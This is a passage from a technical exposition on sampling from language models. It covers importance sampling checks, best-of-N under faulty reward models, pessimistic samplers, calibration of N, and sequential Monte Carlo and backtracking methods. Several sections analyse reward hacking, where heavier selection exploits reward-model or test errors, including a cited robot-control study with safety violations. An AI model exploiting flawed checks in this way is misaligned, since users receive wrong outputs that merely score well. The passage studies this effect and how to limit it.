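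Another check is to plot the estimate against the number of draws, using the raw weights. If the first good program appears at draw 400,000, the estimated share jumps from 0 to 71%, then drifts down until the next one appears. An earlier version of the Pareto paper, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015), plots 100 runs of an exponential example with infinite variance, and the plain importance sampling estimates still make large jumps at 100,000 draws. Capping or smoothing the weights makes the lines steadier, which can hide these jumps. A jump means that a few draws dominate the estimate, but a flat line may only mean that the first jump hasn't happened yet. Jumps also don't prove that the final estimate is wrong. Knuth saw huge fluctuations in his estimates of path counts, but exact computation later showed that they were surprisingly accurate.

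The last check is to estimate the same quantity from an independent proposal, such as a different prompt or another model, weighting each draw by the density ratio for the proposal it came from. Suppose the second proposal writes good programs half the time. After weighting, its draws give an estimated share of good programs of 50%, compared with 0 from the base model's 1,000 draws, and its estimate of $Z$ is twice as large. When two estimates of $Z$ disagree, the lower one is more suspect, because Chatterjee and Diaconis show that too few draws usually make the mean weight too low.

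This check detects a region that one proposal reaches and the other misses, so its value depends on how different the proposals are. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) shows that several proposals can produce well-balanced weights while all sampling the same part of the target, and it suggests counting the effectively distinct proposals as a separate measure. If every correct program needs an algorithm that neither proposal ever uses, the two estimates will agree and both will be wrong. Pooling the draws before comparing the separate estimates would hide any disagreement between them.

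## Choosing among samples when the reward model makes mistakes

So far, the score used to pick an output has always agreed with the true reward. In practice, unit tests miss bugs, and a trained reward model can rate a wrong answer above a right one. Drawing more samples then raises both the chance that the candidates include a good output and the chance that they include a bad one with an undeservedly high score.

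### How far best-of-N can move from the base model

As the ceiling $Np$ implies, best-of-N multiplies any output's base probability by at most $N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs have the same score:

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a sample from the base model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the A, B, C example, answer C has $F = 1$ and $F^- = 0.9$, so best-of-4 returns it with probability $1-0.9^4 = 0.344$. That is 3.4 times its base probability, which is below the cap of 4.

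Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which many papers give as its exact value. To derive this formula, suppose every output has a tiny probability, and let $u$ be the share of the base model's probability on outputs that score no higher than a given one. Best-of-N produces that output $Nu^{N-1}$ times as often as the base model does. Under best-of-N, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the log of this ratio averages $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The true divergence is smaller when some outputs are common. For best-of-4 in the toy case, the divergence is 0.52 and the formula gives 0.64. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, but the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

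A modest KL divergence from the base model gives little protection against rare scoring errors. Choosing the highest-scoring of $N = 10{,}000$ samples gives a divergence of at most 8.2 nats. But if the reward model wrongly scores one in every 10,000 of the base model's outputs above all the others, 63% of the selected outputs will be ones it scored wrongly.

### False positives

Suppose the tests for the programming prompt are incomplete. Good programs still have a total base probability of one in a million and all pass, but bad programs with a total probability of one in ten thousand pass too. The probability that a passing program is good is then $0.000001/0.000101$, or about 1%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one program passes, but it doesn't change this probability.

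Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let $a$ be the probability that one draw is both good and accepted, and $s$ the probability that it is accepted at all. If the user picks at random among the accepted draws, the chance of ending up with a good one is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The second factor, the chance that anything is accepted, approaches 1, so the limit is $a/s$, the checker's precision on this prompt.

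Scoring bad programs above good ones can be worse than scoring them equally. Suppose instead that the only faulty scores belong to bad programs with a total probability of one in ten million, a tenth of the good programs' total, and that the reward model scores them slightly above the good ones. Best-of-N then returns a good program only if the draws include a good one and none of the overrated ones.

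| Draws $N$ | Perfect scores | Bad programs with probability 1 in 10,000 tie with good ones | Bad programs with probability 1 in 10 million beat good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| 2.4 million | 90.9% | 1.0% | 71.5% |
| 10 million | 100% | 1.0% | 36.8% |
| 100 million | 100% | 1.0% | 0.005% |

The last column shows over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. The success rate peaks at about 2.4 million draws and then falls almost to zero, because the reward model misscores outputs that would not appear in an ordinary test. Iyengar proves in general that when the highest-scoring sample is selected, the success rate approaches the share of good outputs in the top score group as $N$ grows.

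Errors in real checkers also limit the accuracy that resampling can reach. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 per task for MBPP, both coding benchmarks. They selected programs that passed the benchmarks' original tests, then used longer, hidden test suites to judge whether these were correct. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling, because the share of their passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on one try.

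Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result on the same two benchmarks, where wrong programs from stronger models passed the tests more often. On HumanEval, the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because this rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while precision is the share of passing programs that are right. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs passing, has a precision of 97%. A model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, has a precision of 88%. The stronger model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes far fewer of them.

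The same arithmetic applies to hard prompts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) writes the share of passing answers that are wrong as $(1-\alpha)\epsilon/\rho$, where $\alpha$ is the share of all answers that are correct, $\epsilon$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, and $\rho$ is the overall pass rate. If $\epsilon$ stays the same, wrong answers make up a larger share of passes as passes become rarer. Human experts rechecked passing answers to mathematics problems and found more false positives when a pass had taken more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated how common these false positives were. A pass that first appears after thousands of failures therefore deserves more suspicion than one that appears on the third try.

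A second check helps if it catches different mistakes. To raise the precision on the programming prompt from 1% to 50%, it would have to reject 99% of the false positives and keep every good program. Repeated checks by similar judges may help much less. In Iyengar's data on a set of 500 competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls accepted 5.2% more wrong answers than a single call did, but only 2.6% more correct ones. Voting lowers the ceiling whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, as it did on 61% of these problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls rejected more wrong answers than one call did, and the success rate at 64 samples rose by 4.8 percentage points.

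### Regret, error and coverage

Huang and colleagues ask how much true reward a selection method must lose when its reward model $\hat r$ differs from the true reward $r^*$. For a fixed prompt, choose a comparison policy $\pi^*$, which can be any distribution whose performance we would like to match. Their results use these quantities:

- Regret is the average true reward of $\pi^*$ minus that of the selection method.
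- The squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is the average of $(\hat r - r^*)^2$ over the base model's outputs.
- Average coverage $C$ is, as before, the average density ratio under $\pi^*$.
- Worst-case coverage $C_\infty$ is the largest such ratio.

The link between them is a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz). For any distribution $\pi$ with density ratio $\rho$ and average coverage $C_\pi$,

$$E_\pi\,|\hat r - r^*| = E_{\pi_0}\big[\rho\,|\hat r - r^*|\big] \le \sqrt{E_{\pi_0}[\rho^2]\;\varepsilon^2} = \sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

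A reward model that is accurate on typical outputs can thus have an error up to $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ times larger on the outputs of a better policy.

Huang and colleagues show that some of this loss is unavoidable. For any selection method and any coverage level $C \ge 16$ that the base model allows, they construct a true reward, a reward model with error $\varepsilon$, and a comparison policy with coverage at most $C$ for which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. More sampling can't lower this bound, because the method has no access to the true reward. This is a worst-case result, and the regret may be much lower with a particular reward model.

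For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1, their upper bound on regret has two terms. Without constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the $N$ samples is as good as the comparison policy's outputs, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term accounts for selection errors. It follows from the inequality above, because best-of-N has a density ratio of at most $N$ and therefore a coverage of at most $N$.

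Take $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so that the squared error is 0.0001:

| Draws $N$ | Missing good outputs, $C/N$ | Selection errors, $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 2,150 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 3.2 |

Regret can't exceed 1 here, so the theorem guarantees nothing for entries above 1. The two terms are equal at $N = (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, or about 2,150, where each is $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3} = 0.46$. The corresponding figure from the lower bound, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, is 0.32.

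These numbers leave out constants, so they mainly show how the two rates differ. If the error falls to 0.001, the best $N$ rises to 10,000 and best-of-N's figure falls to 0.10, while the lower bound falls to 0.032. The gap grows from a factor of 1.5 to 3. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is real by showing that, for every $N$, there is a problem with bounded coverage on which best-of-N's regret is at least of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even though a regret of order $\varepsilon$ is possible.

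Best-of-N does better when worst-case coverage is also small. The first term is then $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, which becomes negligible once $N$ is a few times $C_\infty$, so the regret can match the lower bound up to a logarithm. This covers pass/fail rewards, because if the comparison policy is the base model restricted to the good set, every density ratio on that set is $1/p$ and $C = C_\infty$.

For the programming prompt, coverage is a million, so the reward model must be extremely accurate. The incomplete tests misjudge one program in 10,000, which gives an average squared error of 0.0001. Multiplying this by the coverage gives 100, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. A reward model that gave every program a score of 0 would be useless, but its average squared error would be only one in a million, a hundred times lower than that of the tests. When successes are rare,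 the average error must be far below $p$ to be good evidence that a reward model is useful.

### A sampler that limits the damage

Best-of-N uses a single number, $N$, to control both how widely it searches and how much it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. Its target maximises the average of $\hat r$ minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the base model:

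$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Here the penalty is $\beta/2$ times the chi-squared divergence defined earlier, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows linearly with the score, whereas in the usual tilted target it grows exponentially.

The method is a form of approximate rejection sampling:

1. Draw $N$ outputs from the base model and score them.
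2. Find the $\lambda$ at which the weights $w_i = \max\{0, (\hat r_i-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Compute the largest possible weight, $M = (r_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
4. Go through a second batch of $N$ draws, accept each with probability $w_i/M$, and return the first one accepted.
5. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

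Suppose the first batch is A, B, A, C, with scores 0, 1, 0 and 2, and $\beta = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the weights are 0, 1, 0 and 3, which average 1, and $M$ is 3, so the acceptance probabilities are 0 for A, one third for B and 1 for C. If we reuse the same four draws for step 4, as in the paper's experiments, the method returns B a third of the time and C otherwise.

When scores lie between 0 and 1, linear weighting can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most about $1/\beta + 1$, however large $N$ is. At $\beta = 0.05$ that factor is 21, while an exponential tilt with the same $\beta$ can raise a probability by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore describes linear weighting as the more pessimistic strategy.

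For any fixed $\beta$ and large enough $N$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \varepsilon^2/\beta$. In the example with $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt C$, or about 0.0003, makes each of the three terms about 0.32, which matches the lower bound. This requires about $1/\beta$, or 3,200, draws, somewhat more than the best $N$ for best-of-N. Drawing more samples can still reduce performance, but not below the guaranteed level.

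The method also helps with the rare overrated programs. Suppose good programs score 1, overrated ones 1.01 and all others 0. At $\beta = 1.1\times10^{-6}$, good and overrated programs get almost the same weight, so about 91% of the target's outputs are good. This share holds as $N$ grows, while best-of-N peaks at 71.5% and then collapses. However, this $\beta$ was chosen knowing $p$, and at $\beta = 10^{-10}$ the target contains only overrated programs. For the incomplete tests, the success rate can't exceed about 1% at any $\beta$, because good and bad programs have the same score and no rule based only on scores can separate them.

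### The experiments, including the ties

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with small open models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level multiple-choice questions. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt, then repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192 and applied each method to them. The four reward models ranged from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to the much larger ARMO-RM. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, with standard errors:

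| Base model and task | Reward model | Best-of-N at $N=8{,}192$ | Chi-squared sampler, best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.61 ± 1.13 | +0.87 ± 0.94 |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +13.12 ± 0.96 | +12.44 ± 0.88 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | LLAMA-RM | +41.74 ± 4.35 | +41.47 ± 4.30 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.10 ± 1.96 | +4.15 ± 1.77 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +63.69 ± 1.76 | +53.19 ± 1.77 |

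With the weakest reward model, Phi-3-Mini did worse on school mathematics using best-of-N than using a single random sample. The chi-squared sampler avoided this loss, but its gain of 0.87% was within one standard error of zero. With better reward models, the two methods often performed about equally, and best-of-N was clearly better for Mistral-7B with ARMO-RM.

The comparison also favours the chi-squared sampler, because the table uses the best $\beta$ for that sampler but fixes best-of-N at 8,192 draws. When Huang and colleagues tuned $N$ as well, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to the pass/fail rewards, for which their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. They expect larger differences for finer-grained rewards, such as the correctness of a whole proof, but did not test this.

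On one school problem, ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so with enough draws best-of-N would always pick a correct answer. A cautious method loses accuracy in such a case. You can't tell from a reward model's average error whether its top scores are trustworthy.

### The case for best-of-N under win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion than the previous paper. They argue that in open-ended tasks such as conversation, nobody observes a numerical true reward, and people, or models standing in for them, only choose which of two answers is better. The paper therefore measures success by win rate, the probability that a selected output beats a random output from the base model, with ties counting half.

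It also replaces the squared error with a pairwise error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank two outputs drawn from the base model differently. If the outputs are tied under one but not the other, that counts as half a disagreement.

Finally, it measures distance from the base model by the excess mass $\mathcal E_M$, the part of the comparison policy's probability that lies above $M$ times the base probability. This is never larger than the coverage profile at $M$. Up to constants and logarithms, best-of-N then loses at most

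$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal E_N$$

in win rate relative to the comparison policy. The trade-off is the same as before: larger $N$ leaves less of the comparison policy out of reach but gives the reward model's mistakes more influence. This time, though, Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound. Every selection method faces some problem on which it loses at least the smallest value of $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal E_M$ over all $M$, up to a constant. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is therefore optimal up to a logarithm.

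Best-of-N still gets worse if $N$ is too large, which motivates a variant that penalises excess mass. This variant draws $N$ outputs, keeps the top-scoring $N/M$, and returns one of those at random. With $M = 100$ and 10,000 draws, it picks at random from the best 100. This approximates the base model restricted to its top-scoring 1% of outputs, so the density ratio stays at most about 100 even with a million draws. The loss is at most of order $\mathcal E_M + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + 1/N$, and none of these terms grows with $N$.

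If the chi-squared divergence of the comparison policy is 1,000 and the reward model misorders one pair in 10,000, the best $M$ is about $\sqrt{1{,}000/0.0001}$, or 3,200, and the loss is of order 0.32. Because the user has to choose $M$ without knowing these quantities, Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when performance doesn't have to hold up at large $N$.

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues because the two papers use different assumptions about the reward model and different goals for the output. A reward model that doubles every score ranks all pairs correctly, so its pairwise error is zero, but its squared error can be large. Conversely, tiny errors can misorder many outputs that are almost equally good while barely affecting the squared error. A small pairwise error also can't guarantee a high average reward, since it doesn't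 measure how much better one output is than another.

The objective matters just as much. The lower bound for average reward relies on rare outputs with very high rewards. These have little effect on win rate, because an output at the 99.9th percentile already beats 99.9% of the base model's outputs, and a better one can add only 0.1 percentage points. Sriraman and Block use this difference to construct problems where the chi-squared sampler's loss in win rate, even at its best $\beta$, is larger than their variant's by any chosen factor. Win rate against the base model seems a sensible measure for everyday chat, where slightly better answers are worth having, but it is a poor measure when only one sample in a million is a working proof.

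For pass/fail rewards, both papers conclude that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal, because win rate is then average reward on a different scale. Neither theory helps with the programming prompt with incomplete tests, because its pairwise error is about one in 10,000 and finding good programs takes an $N$ of around a million, which makes $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ about 100.

### Choosing N on held-out true rewards

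The formulas for the best $N$ depend on the coverage and the reward model's error, which users rarely know. A more practical method is to measure the true reward on a sample of prompts, for example with expert grading or a longer test suite, and choose the $N$ that does best.

One pool of outputs per prompt is enough to test every smaller $N$. Draw $n$ outputs, get both the reward model's score and the true reward for each, and sort them from lowest to highest score. Best-of-N returns the output in position $i$ when a random subset of size $N$ contains it and nothing above it. If no scores are tied, the estimated average true reward is therefore

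$$\sum_{i=N}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{n}{N}}\; r^*_i.$$

Suppose that of ten outputs, only those with the second- and third-highest scores are correct. The estimated success rate is 20% at $N=1$, 43% at $N=4$, 20% again at $N=8$ and zero at $N=10$. The $N$ to use is the one where the average of such curves over many prompts peaks. The reported success rate should then be measured on a second set of prompts, because the maximum of a noisy curve is biased upward. The pool should also be much larger than the largest $N$ considered, since when $N$ equals the pool size, the estimate depends on only one output per prompt.

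*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) automates this kind of calibration with the HedgeTune algorithm. Using only the reward-model scores and true rewards for a set of prompts and responses, HedgeTune finds the setting that maximizes average true reward. The setting can be $N$ or the softness of soft best-of-N, which sometimes picks an output other than the one with the highest score.

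Softness alone is not a reliable fix. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested several levels of softness at $N = 75$ on robot-control models. No single level gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

Iyengar used labelled samples to choose the number of draws, the model and the amount of checking together. Given labelled samples from half of the tasks, typically 8 to 64 per task, the best version of the method came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on the other half. The right choices depended on one another. For an agent fixing real software bugs, rejecting patches that a checker scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt, because it could not replace a correct patch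 that was rejected. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better.

Predictions beyond the sampled range were less reliable. When the highest-scoring sample was chosen, Iyengar's model had an average error of 3.3 percentage points on the software task, twice that of a simple fitted curve. It is safer to choose an $N$ within the measured range and to measure again whenever the base model changes, because the same checker can make different mistakes on a new model's outputs.

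The measure should also include a penalty for wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each false positive and counted zero if nothing passed. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with high penalties it was zero. On the programming prompt with incomplete tests, there are 100 false positives for every good program, so submitting whatever passes is worthwhile only if the penalty for a bad program is less than a hundredth of the value of a good one.

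An ordinary pilot can't find the best $N$ for a prompt this hard, because a thousand draws will almost certainly contain no good program. Running the tests on many draws and labeling only the programs that pass takes less work. About a million draws would yield 100 passing programs, on average one of them good. If an expert found that all 100 were wrong, which would happen 37% of the time, the $3/N$ rule would imply that the tests' precision is below about 3%, and no larger $N$ could raise the success rate above that.

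## Steering text while it is being generated

Best-of-N scores only finished outputs, so it uses as much computation on a program that went wrong in its first line as on a good one. If the sampler can score unfinished text, it can drop poor starts early and use the computation on better ones. The usual way to do this is sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also called particle filtering, which extends many partial texts, called particles, in parallel.

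### Extend, weight, resample

SMC repeats three operations, which *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out for language models. When the base model supplies the tokens, they are:

1. **Extend.** The base model adds a token to each particle, or a longer step such as a line of code.
2. **Weight.** Each particle's weight is multiplied by its new partial score divided by its old one.
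3. **Resample.** If the ESS falls below a threshold, the sampler draws a new set of $N$ particles from the old set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. It then makes all the weights equal.

Suppose four partial programs each have a score of 0.2, and one more line changes the scores to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so resampling produces on average two copies of the best program and one of the next. Each of the two weakest programs has a 59% chance of disappearing.

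Without resampling, the product of a text's ratios is its final score divided by its starting score, because the intermediate scores cancel. If the final score is the true reward, the weighted particles therefore represent the base model's distribution multiplied by the reward, whatever the intermediate scores were.

This cancellation fails in another common version, which multiplies the weight by the score itself at each step (*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, 2026). Suppose two correct programs both end with a score of 1, but one scored 0.9 at each of five earlier steps and the other scored 0.5. The first program then gets about 19 times the weight of the second.

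The ideal partial score is the expected final reward given the text so far:

$$V^*(x) = E_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[r(y) \mid y \text{ begins with } x\right].$$

For a pass/fail reward, this is the chance that the base model will finish the text successfully. For an exponentially tilted target, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of $r(y)$. If $a$ is a possible next step after the text $x$, the target's probability for that step is

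$$\pi^*(a\mid x) = \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{V^*(x,a)}{V^*(x)}.$$

With the ideal score, we could therefore sample exactly from the target one step at a time. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this score minimises the variance of the weights but is generally intractable, so people design a score by hand or train a model to predict the ideal one. A worse score makes SMC less efficient but leaves the target unchanged, as long as it never gives zero to a text that could still succeed.

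### Two ways for success to be one in a million

Suppose a good program takes six steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time if the earlier ones are right. The probability of getting all six right is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The ideal score starts there, rises tenfold after each correct step and drops to zero after a wrong one. We can therefore resample each step until the score rises, which takes ten tries on average. The whole program then takes about 60 one-step tries, compared with about a million complete programs under plain sampling.

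Now suppose the base model always gets five of the steps right but gets the remaining one right only once in a million tries. Every partial text has the same score, one in a million, until that step, so selecting among them earlier doesn't help, and the step still takes a million tries. Working in stages avoids rewriting the five easy steps each time, which reduces the computation by a factor of six at most.

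The difficulty of a step depends partly on where the score reflects progress. If the difficult step were 20 tokens long and each token had a 50% chance of being right, the chance of getting the whole step right would again be about one in a million. A perfect score after every token would reduce the number of token draws needed to about 40, while a score available only at the end of the step would not reduce it at all.

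This reduction in sampling assumes that the score is already available. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular way to train one by having the base model finish many partial texts and fitting a predictor to the resulting rewards. On the six-step prompt, a correct first step leads to success only once in 100,000 completions, so a 95% chance of seeing a success from it takes about 300,000 completions. Doing this for ten candidate first steps takes 3 million, as many as plain sampling needs to solve the prompt. A useful score for such a prompt must therefore come from another source, such as training on easier prompts or a measure of progress that doesn't require a successful completion.

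### How many particles are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error of SMC with imperfect scores. Their bound uses step-level coverage, $C_{\text{act}}$, which is the largest density ratio between the target and the base model for any single step:

$$C_{\text{act}} = \max_{x,a}\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} = \max_{x,a}\frac{V^*(x,a)}{V^*(x)}.$$

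The largest density ratio at any single step is 10 when the difficulty is spread evenly over six steps, and a million when one step has all of it. The largest density ratio for whole programs is a million in both cases. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the whole-text ratio can reach $2^H$ over $H$ steps even when no single step has a ratio above 2.

Let $\hat V$ be the score actually used. At step $h$, let $\chi^2_h$ be the chi-squared divergence between two distributions over partial texts, the base model weighted by $V^*$ and the base model weighted by $\hat V$. If the final score is exact, SMC with $N$ particles that resamples at every step has a total variation error of at most

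$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}}{N}}\left(H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{\chi^2_h}\right).$$

Perfect scores make every $\chi^2_h$ zero. With $H = 6$ and $C_{\text{act}} = 10$, an error of 0.1 then requires $N = 36\times10/0.01 = 36{,}000$ particles, or 216,000 one-step draws. (The general theorem assumes positive scores, so wrong steps would need a negligible score instead of zero.)

We can calculate the required number of particles directly. Wrong steps get zero weight, so every particle that survives resampling is correct so far. The run fails only if all $N$ particles take a wrong step at the same time, which has probability $0.9^N$ at each step. With 39 particles, the chance that this happens in at least one of the six steps is 9.5%. The theorem therefore requires about 900 times as many particles as needed.

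The gap comes from the proof, which bounds the sampling error by the error in SMC's estimate of $Z$, the target's normalising constant. With 39 particles, that estimate has a relative standard error of about 157%, because the number of correct particles varies widely from step to step. That variation barely affects the output, since one correct particle is enough to continue. The proof also adds up the sizes of the errors at all six steps, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The final statement also drops a factor of one half, and keeping it would reduce 36,000 to 9,000.

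The theorem is more useful for seeing how imperfect scores affect the number of particles needed. Golowich and colleagues show that $\chi^2_h + 1$ is the average of $\hat V/V^*$ times the average of $V^*/\hat V$, with both averages taken under the target. Suppose the score is double what it should be on half of the target's partial texts and half what it should be on the rest. Both averages are 1.25, so $\chi^2_h$ is 0.56, and the bound for the six-step program rises from 36,000 particles to about 95,000. Multiplying every score by the same constant has no effect.

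If a score is almost zero for a few texts that will succeed, $\chi^2_h$ can be enormous. A second version of the theorem replaces it with the coverage profile, so that texts with extreme scoring errors add only their probability under the target to the bound. If the score wrongly rejects 1% of the target's partial texts at one step, the error bound rises by about one percentage point, regardless of the number of particles.

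### Adding rejection, and the need to look ahead

Ordinary SMC needs more particles for longer texts even when the score is perfect. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and a target that writes 1 two-thirds of the time. A single particle always has all the weight, so SMC with one particle returns the base model's output. With two particles, each position is a 1 about 58% of the time. With $N$ particles, the shortfall at each position is roughly proportional to $1/N$, so over a text of length $H$ the shortfalls add up to order $H/N$. The natural variation in the number of 1s grows only as $\sqrt H$. To keep the total shortfall within that variation, $N$ must be at least of order $\sqrt H$.

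Their variant, SMC-RS, removes this bias with rejection sampling. It picks a surviving particle at random, extends it by one step, and accepts the result with probability $\hat V(\text{new})/(\eta\,\hat V(\text{old}))$, where $\eta$ is at least the largest possible ratio of new score to old. It repeats this until it has $N$ accepted particles, then moves to the next step. One particle's acceptance no longer depends on the others' scores. The error is at most

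$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\chi^2_h},$$

which is zero for a perfect score even with one particle. On the six-step program, SMC-RS with one particle is the same procedure as trying each step until the score rises, with the same average of 60 tries.

With the scores that are wrong by a factor of two, the bound for SMC-RS gives about 1,400 particles instead of ordinary SMC's 95,000. Each acceptance can take up to 40 tries, because the score may rise by four times as much as it should. The total is then about 340,000 one-step draws, compared with 570,000 for ordinary SMC.

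Another variant puts the whole SMC run in a rejection loop, restarting it with a probability that depends on the run's estimate of $Z$. If every score is within a constant factor of the ideal one, the error falls exponentially in $N$ rather than as $1/\sqrt N$.

All these methods choose which particles to keep before seeing any later scores. Golowich and colleagues prove that no such method can work for all long texts with only $\log H/(4\log\log H)$ particles, even if $C_{\text{act}}$ is 2 and every score is within a factor of about 20 of the ideal. Their proof uses scores that react late, so at some steps the method has to guess or divide its particles between the options, and repeated divisions eventually leave too few on the right path. The formula gives only 1.3 particles for a text of a million steps, so the result matters little in practice at ordinary lengths. It does show that no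 fixed number of particles is enough at every length. They leave open the gap between this bound and the much larger numbers known to suffice.

### Going back a step

Rohatgi and colleagues show how small score errors accumulate when a sampler builds one text without backtracking. In their example, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text is good if it contains no *c*. The score is correct except that it is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ for every text ending in *a*. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, the total variation error reaches about 0.55.

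A delayed score can be worse. If the score after each token depends only on the tokens before it, all candidates for that token get the same score, and the sampler reproduces the base model. A token affects the score only one step later, after it has been chosen.

Their method, VGB, uses that later information by sometimes deleting a token. At a partial text $x$, it gives each possible next token $a$ a weight of $\pi_0(a\mid x)\hat V(x,a)$ and gives deletion of the last token a weight of $\hat V(x)$. It then picks a move with probability proportional to these weights. (Half the time it stays where it is, a technical device to make the process settle down.)

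Suppose the current score is 0.3, and there are two possible next tokens, each with a base probability of one half and each leading to a score of 0.1. The weights are 0.3 for deleting the last token and 0.05 for adding each new one, so VGB deletes 75% of the time. If the next scores had averaged 0.3, as ideal scores would, it would have deleted only half the time. VGB visits an overrated text more often, but also deletes from it more often. These two effects balance exactly, so in the long run the finished texts follow the target if the final reward is exact.

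Backtracking is slow. If all scores are within a constant factor of the ideal, a run takes on the order of $H^2$ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. Only about one run in $H$ ends on a finished text, so the total is of order $H^3$, though a modified version reduces this to $H^2$. The moves must also happen one after another, while SMC can extend all its particles at once and finishes in $H$ rounds.

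Golowich and colleagues prove that the two approaches are closely related. They define a version of SMC in which each particle independently gets a random number of extensions, and match its random choices with VGB's. For the proof, they give VGB an extra starting state that connects only to the empty text. When the SMC version starts from $N$ empty texts, it produces each partial text exactly as many times as VGB reaches it by moving forward, rather than by deletion, during $N$ excursions from the extra state. The SMC version explores in parallel the branches that VGB explores one at a time.

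Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks. In one, they used Qwen-2.5-0.5B to write Python test cases and compared 1,000 correct outputs each from VGB and from step-by-step sampling without backtracking against the target distribution. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for sampling without backtracking. The two methods matched the distribution of value types in the test cases about equally well. VGB's gains generally required extra computation.

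### Scores that are only approximately consistent

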